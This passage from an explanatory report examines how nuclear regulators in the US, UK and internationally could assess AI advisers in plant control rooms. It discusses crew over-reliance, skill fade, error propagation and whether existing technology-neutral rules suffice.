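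Under both arrangements, only licensed people may handle the controls that directly change the reactor's power, and the plant must follow an NRC-approved staffing plan. But eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) relaxes supervision of other equipment during load following, when a plant automatically adjusts its output to demand. Either an operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with stricter limits than usual must be able to immediately refuse a demand that could endanger the plant.

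Neither section mentions AI or distinguishes automation that follows fixed rules from automation that has learned its behaviour. The difference could matter, because Framatome's learned controllers broke a safety limit in some simulated runs while following changes in demand. An owner would be wise to leave refusals to a fixed rule, even though this section doesn't require it.

A loss of diagnostic skill should matter less at a plant that can handle accidents without operator action. The owner would still need to show that operators misled by an AI couldn't turn off the equipment the plant relies on to do so.

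### What a human factors review examines

NRC reviewers use the manual NUREG-0711 to judge whether a control room's design suits the people who will work there. The agency last revised the manual in 2012, before today's AI advisers existed, but much of it applies to them.

The review covers the owner's design work from beginning to end. The owner studies past events at similar plants and decides which functions to give to people and which to machines. For each human task, the owner works out what information, time and skill it requires, and then how many staff the plant needs and what qualifications they must have. The owner also identifies the human actions that matter most to safety, partly by using the plant's probabilistic risk assessment. The displays, procedures and training should all reflect the results.

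The owner then has to validate the complete design. Crews work through realistic disturbances in a simulator, including some with failed instruments or displays, and the owner compares their performance with criteria set in advance. Once the plant is running, the owner monitors whether performance stays at that level.

To test an AI adviser, the owner could add wrong advice to these scenarios and see whether recently trained crews can catch a bad diagnosis. Monitoring could reveal a later decline in this skill only if the plant kept giving crews wrong advice in the simulator.

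### Advice from the IAEA and a trial without a real AI

The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, presents experts' opinions, and member states have not reached a consensus on them. It leaves the safety and security of AI to a separate publication, but some of its advice directly concerns errors and over-reliance.

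The IAEA warns that a person who accepts every recommendation from an AI is not a safeguard against its errors. It therefore advises plants to consider the person's performance when they evaluate the AI's. It also recommends isolating AI from safety-critical systems such as reactor control, but does not ban its use there. In the same report, it says that an AI for reactor control would need strict limits.

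An AI can make other equipment more important to safety. If a safety-significant AI relies on a sensor that used to have a minor role, the IAEA advises the owner to reassess the sensor's safety classification. Otherwise, a plant might maintain the sensor as ordinary equipment while depending on it in an emergency.

The IAEA also describes how a plant could increase an AI's autonomy in stages. The AI first makes recommendations while operators run the plant as before. If it performs well, it takes on tasks under human supervision, and it may eventually work alone. The plant should set measures of success for each stage in advance.

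Giving the AI control in stages is safer than giving it full control at once, but good results under supervision can be misleading because they may depend on corrections by experienced operators or on a year without unusual disturbances. The plant should record every correction and test the AI on rare events before removing supervision.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran a trial review of a hypothetical AI system that monitors live plant data for anomalies. Regulators from countries including Canada, France, Japan, Britain and the United States supported the trial. The agency's *AI in nuclear operations* reports that about 30 regulators, plant owners and technology specialists met in Toronto in October 2025 to examine the case.

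According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, an AI's ability to explain its output is not enough for uses with serious safety consequences. Such uses would still need defence in depth and evidence that the training data are accurate and representative.

Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the participants also discussed using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits. They suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. That would catch many errors, unless the AI and the check relied on the same faulty sensor. They raised concerns about workers losing skills, and about legal responsibility if regulators could see live plant data. The trial collected opinions but did not measure how well an AI or its users performed, because the system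 was hypothetical.

### The British duty to reduce risk

British law sets a goal and leaves much of the method to the plant's owner. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation* explains that the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires owners to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, which the industry calls ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

An owner has to take a precaution unless its cost in money, time and trouble is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose an independent temperature display for checking an AI's advice costs £200,000 and would prevent expected harm worth £150,000. The display would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the owner might still have to install it because the cost is only a third higher than the benefit.

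The duty could also favour AI. If an AI were shown to prevent accidents at a reasonable cost, an owner might one day have to justify not using it.

The British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has explored uses of AI through "sandboxing", in which regulators and companies discuss a realistic proposal before anyone applies for permission. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers two proposals for AI that interprets images. ONR found no fundamental conflict with existing rules, and suggested that owners might need extra protective measures during early operation, until they understand the AI's risks better.

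The ONR does not treat these findings as a formal regulatory position, and interpreting images is very different from advising a crew in an emergency. Owners also have trouble proving that a risk is low enough, even for familiar technology, according to industry feedback in the British government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*. AI makes this harder because regulators usually compare a proposal with established good practice. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that, after an earlier trial in 2023, British regulators said little such practice existed for AI.

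### A diagnosis aid in the control room

Suppose an American plant wants an AI to suggest a diagnosis when many alarms sound at once. The crew would see the suggestion on a screen and decide what to do. In a similar example in the 2024 paper, the regulators would expect the owner to find the existing standards that apply, identify where they don't fit AI, and propose safeguards for those gaps.

The owner must first decide how serious a failure could be. An AI system that only advises operators doesn't control equipment, but a wrong diagnosis could lead a crew to turn off emergency cooling. The system therefore belongs among those whose failure could seriously affect safety and whose output people must check. In a fast disturbance, the crew might not have time to check, and the system would be closer to one that makes the decision itself.

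In the *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the ONR, an advisory system's rating depends heavily on the scale used. Adelard rates advisory systems as low risk on a scale of autonomy. On a separate scale, it gives the highest rating to systems whose errors are hard to detect and could significantly affect safety functions. A plausible but wrong diagnosis is such an error, and Adelard warns that an advisory system could pose a high risk by misleading operators, so the owner should use the higher rating.

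The owner must also determine whether the aid needs the NRC's approval. The agency's rule on plant changes requires approval if, for example, the aid would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, or could make safety equipment malfunction with a result that the plant's safety analysis doesn't cover. The owner would struggle to rule these out without an accepted way to calculate an AI's failure rate. The IAEA advises contacting the regulator even when an AI doesn't affect the plant's licence.

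The table sets out evidence that would answer the regulators' main concerns, and what the 2024 paper and NUREG-0711 leave open.

| Danger | Evidence from the owner | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An error spreads | A map of all the AI's inputs and connections, tests with missing and drifting sensors, and proof that the protection system works whatever the AI recommends | How often the AI may be wrong, and how many tests are enough |
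| The crew relies on it too much | Simulator trials with right and wrong advice, compared with trials without AI | What share of crews may follow wrong advice |
| Skills fade | Records of how well crews diagnosed faults before the AI arrived, and regular tests with it switched off | How often crews should practise without it, and how much decline is acceptable |

To test whether errors spread, the plant's owner could simulate a leak like the one at Three Mile Island, make one pressure sensor's readings drift, and see whether the AI still finds the leak. The crew would also need instruments that don't depend on the AI. The NRC's policy on common-cause failure in digital systems already calls for independent displays and manual controls for the most critical safety functions.

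Over-reliance is harder to rule out because one plant has few crews. If a plant tested six crews and all of them rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis, almost 40% of similar crews could still accept it (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Plants with the same AI could pool their results, but they would have to agree on a pass mark because NUREG-0711 leaves owners to propose their own criteria.

As evidence that operators keep their skills, the owner could cite the yearly operating tests that US rules require. But those rules predate AI advisers and don't specify whether the AI should be on or off during the tests. A crew could pass every year with the AI's help while gradually losing the ability to diagnose a leak without it. Adelard's risk ratings wouldn't show this loss either, because they exclude safety culture and the gradual loss of skills, which Adelard discusses in a separate report.

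### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

Regulators and the nuclear industry mostly favour applying existing rules to AI. In February 2025 Dennis said the NRC's regulations were flexible enough and its existing safety principles were a "perfect starting point", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*. Dennis added that qualities such as explainability were harder to verify. In Britain, the nuclear regulator, ONR, says research it commissioned in 2021 found its approach to AI "fundamentally sound" but suggested improvements.

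The trade association NEI called for a flexible framework at an NRC workshop, according to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*. The best argument for this is that AI changes faster than regulations. A rule based on the language models of 2024 would already be out of date, but a requirement to keep the reactor cool applies to any technology. Bye likewise argues that the industry needs no new safety principles for AI.

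Critics of relying on existing rules answer that principles don't specify what evidence an owner should provide. Adelard considers current AI standards too immature to provide a solid basis for assessment. It notes that many organisations have published principles such as transparency and human oversight, but few explain how to apply them to a particular system. Adelard wants the nuclear industry to turn each principle into specific claims and then identify the evidence each claim needs.

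Participants in the Nuclear Energy Agency's trial also wanted guidance specific to AI, including standards for testing it and clearer limits on its use. Earlier, *A Study for the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission on Artificial Intelligence Applications* raised the concern that the industry's interest in AI had outpaced the regulator's ability to set requirements.

Both sides have a financial interest in the outcome. NEI's members would have to pay to meet any additional requirements, and Adelard sells the kind of safety assessment it recommends. The ONR says it has a duty both to support the growth of the companies it regulates and to make sure they comply with the law.

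The NRC's working group put both new regulations and no change among its less desirable options, and Adelard proposes building on the British regulator's existing principles. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how specific the guidance should be.

Existing rules probably give regulators enough authority to reject a dangerous AI, but they don't specify how an owner can prove that a diagnosis aid is acceptable. A guide for that use could require trials in which the aid gives wrong advice and yearly tests of operators with the AI off, and set a pass mark for each. These requirements would not depend on how the AI works, so they would not become outdated with each new model.
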